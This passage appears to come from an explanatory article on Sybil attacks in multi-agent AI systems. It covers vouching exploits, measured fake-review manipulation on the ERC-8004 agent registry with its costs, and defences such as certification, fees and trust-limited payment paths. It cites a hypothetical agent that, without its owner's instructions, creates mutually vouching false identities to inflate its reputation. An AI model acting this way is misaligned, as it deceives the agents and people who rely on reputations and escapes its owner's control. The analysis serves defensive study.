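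To apply the cap, the system must identify which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues expect a registry to supply this information, but unless someone checks the entries, a hostile owner could register two copies of one model under different names.

### One party, many agents

A group that starts with a hostile minority can also end up with a hostile majority if the attacker adds members. Suppose the owner of the three hostile agents registers three more. The group now has five honest agents and six hostile ones, all six with the same owner. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack and the false identities Sybils.

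*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is, without a trusted authority, to stop one attacker from posing as many agents. An agent can test whether strangers are separate by asking them all to solve a puzzle that takes substantial computation, but an attacker with ten times the computing power the puzzle requires can pass as ten strangers. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each one and create any number of identities.

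Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs recommendations from three existing members, three hostile members can admit as many false identities as they like. And if the honest members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with a single machine can earn recommendations from three of them under one name and from three others under another name. In a group with 12 honest members, the attacker can get four identities accepted this way.

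An agent might even create false identities without instructions from its owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that raises its reputation by creating identities that vouch for each other and build up clean histories. Another agent looking for a partner would see what looks like a popular, well-reviewed service.

### Reputation in an open registry

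A large public experiment began in January 2026 with the launch of ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain and posting feedback about them. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can review it. An owner can get around this rule by opening another account.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source.

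| Blockchain | Registered agents | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no other feedback | Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 50,985 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money doesn't prove fraud, because a company may fund accounts for many unrelated users. But Xiong and colleagues also found flagged groups giving the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than honest reviewing. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

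Manipulating ratings is cheap because a review costs only a transaction fee and requires no evidence that the reviewer ever used the agent. At least 98.7 percent of the feedback on each blockchain had no such evidence. If an agent on Base has ten ratings that average 80 out of 100, ten false ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90 and cost about three cents.

The standard warns about Sybils and doesn't present this raw average as a measure of trust. It relies on other services to filter the reviews, but Xiong and colleagues found that these reviewer-reputation services didn't exist yet. The registries have kept growing, reaching more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). A group that recruited its members there by reputation would have little reason to assume an honest majority.

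### Who controls admission?

The most direct defence is to check identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack. However, certification relies on a central authority to give each party exactly one certificate and cancel stolen ones, and the checks usually have to be done by hand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes linking every agent to a responsible person, so that a hundred recommendations from one person's agents count as one, but someone still has to verify that person's identity.

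The authority that vouches for identities may be easy to overlook. Douceur notes that systems identifying computers by their network addresses depend on the organisation that allocates the addresses, and those using keys built into hardware depend on the manufacturer.

Requiring a fee, a deposit or a solved puzzle for each new identity can work without an identity authority. An attacker can then create only as many identities as its money or computing power allows, which is a weak limit if the attacker is rich or the prize is large. If joining costs $10, the three extra agents that overturned the honest majority cost $30. A higher fee would deter more attackers but also shut out honest agents with small budgets. Somebody has to set the fee, and if one party collects it, that party can admit its own agents for free.

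The remaining approach starts from agents that someone already trusts. Traupman cites a proof that Sybils can defeat any reputation system whose scores depend only on the pattern of links between members, not on who the members are. An attacker can build an exact copy of the honest network out of false identities, and every copy gets the same score as its original. To prevent this, the system must treat at least one member differently.

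AgentValve, a system for approving payments between agents, starts from a set of agents assumed to be honest. Each agent limits how much it trusts each of its contacts, and a payment must follow a path with enough trust left at every step. If honest agents extend only two links to the attacker's side, each worth $10, the most they can lose is $20. The attacker can create thousands of false identities (Sybils) behind those links and let them trust each other without limit, but the maximum loss stays at $20. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, losses stayed within the calculated bound.

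An earlier system, SumUp, limited votes in a similar way, which is closer to what a group of debating agents needs. But the protection depends on honest agents' judgement, because the bound rises whenever they trust a hostile agent more. Whoever picks the first trusted agents also has considerable power over who can join.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reduces that power by letting each buyer start from its own trusted network. It rates service providers using 66 million payments between agents. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of what those buyers had spent in total, and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard method based on similar customers. No central party has to choose whom everyone trusts, but a new buyer has no payment history, so it has to borrow someone else's trusted network.
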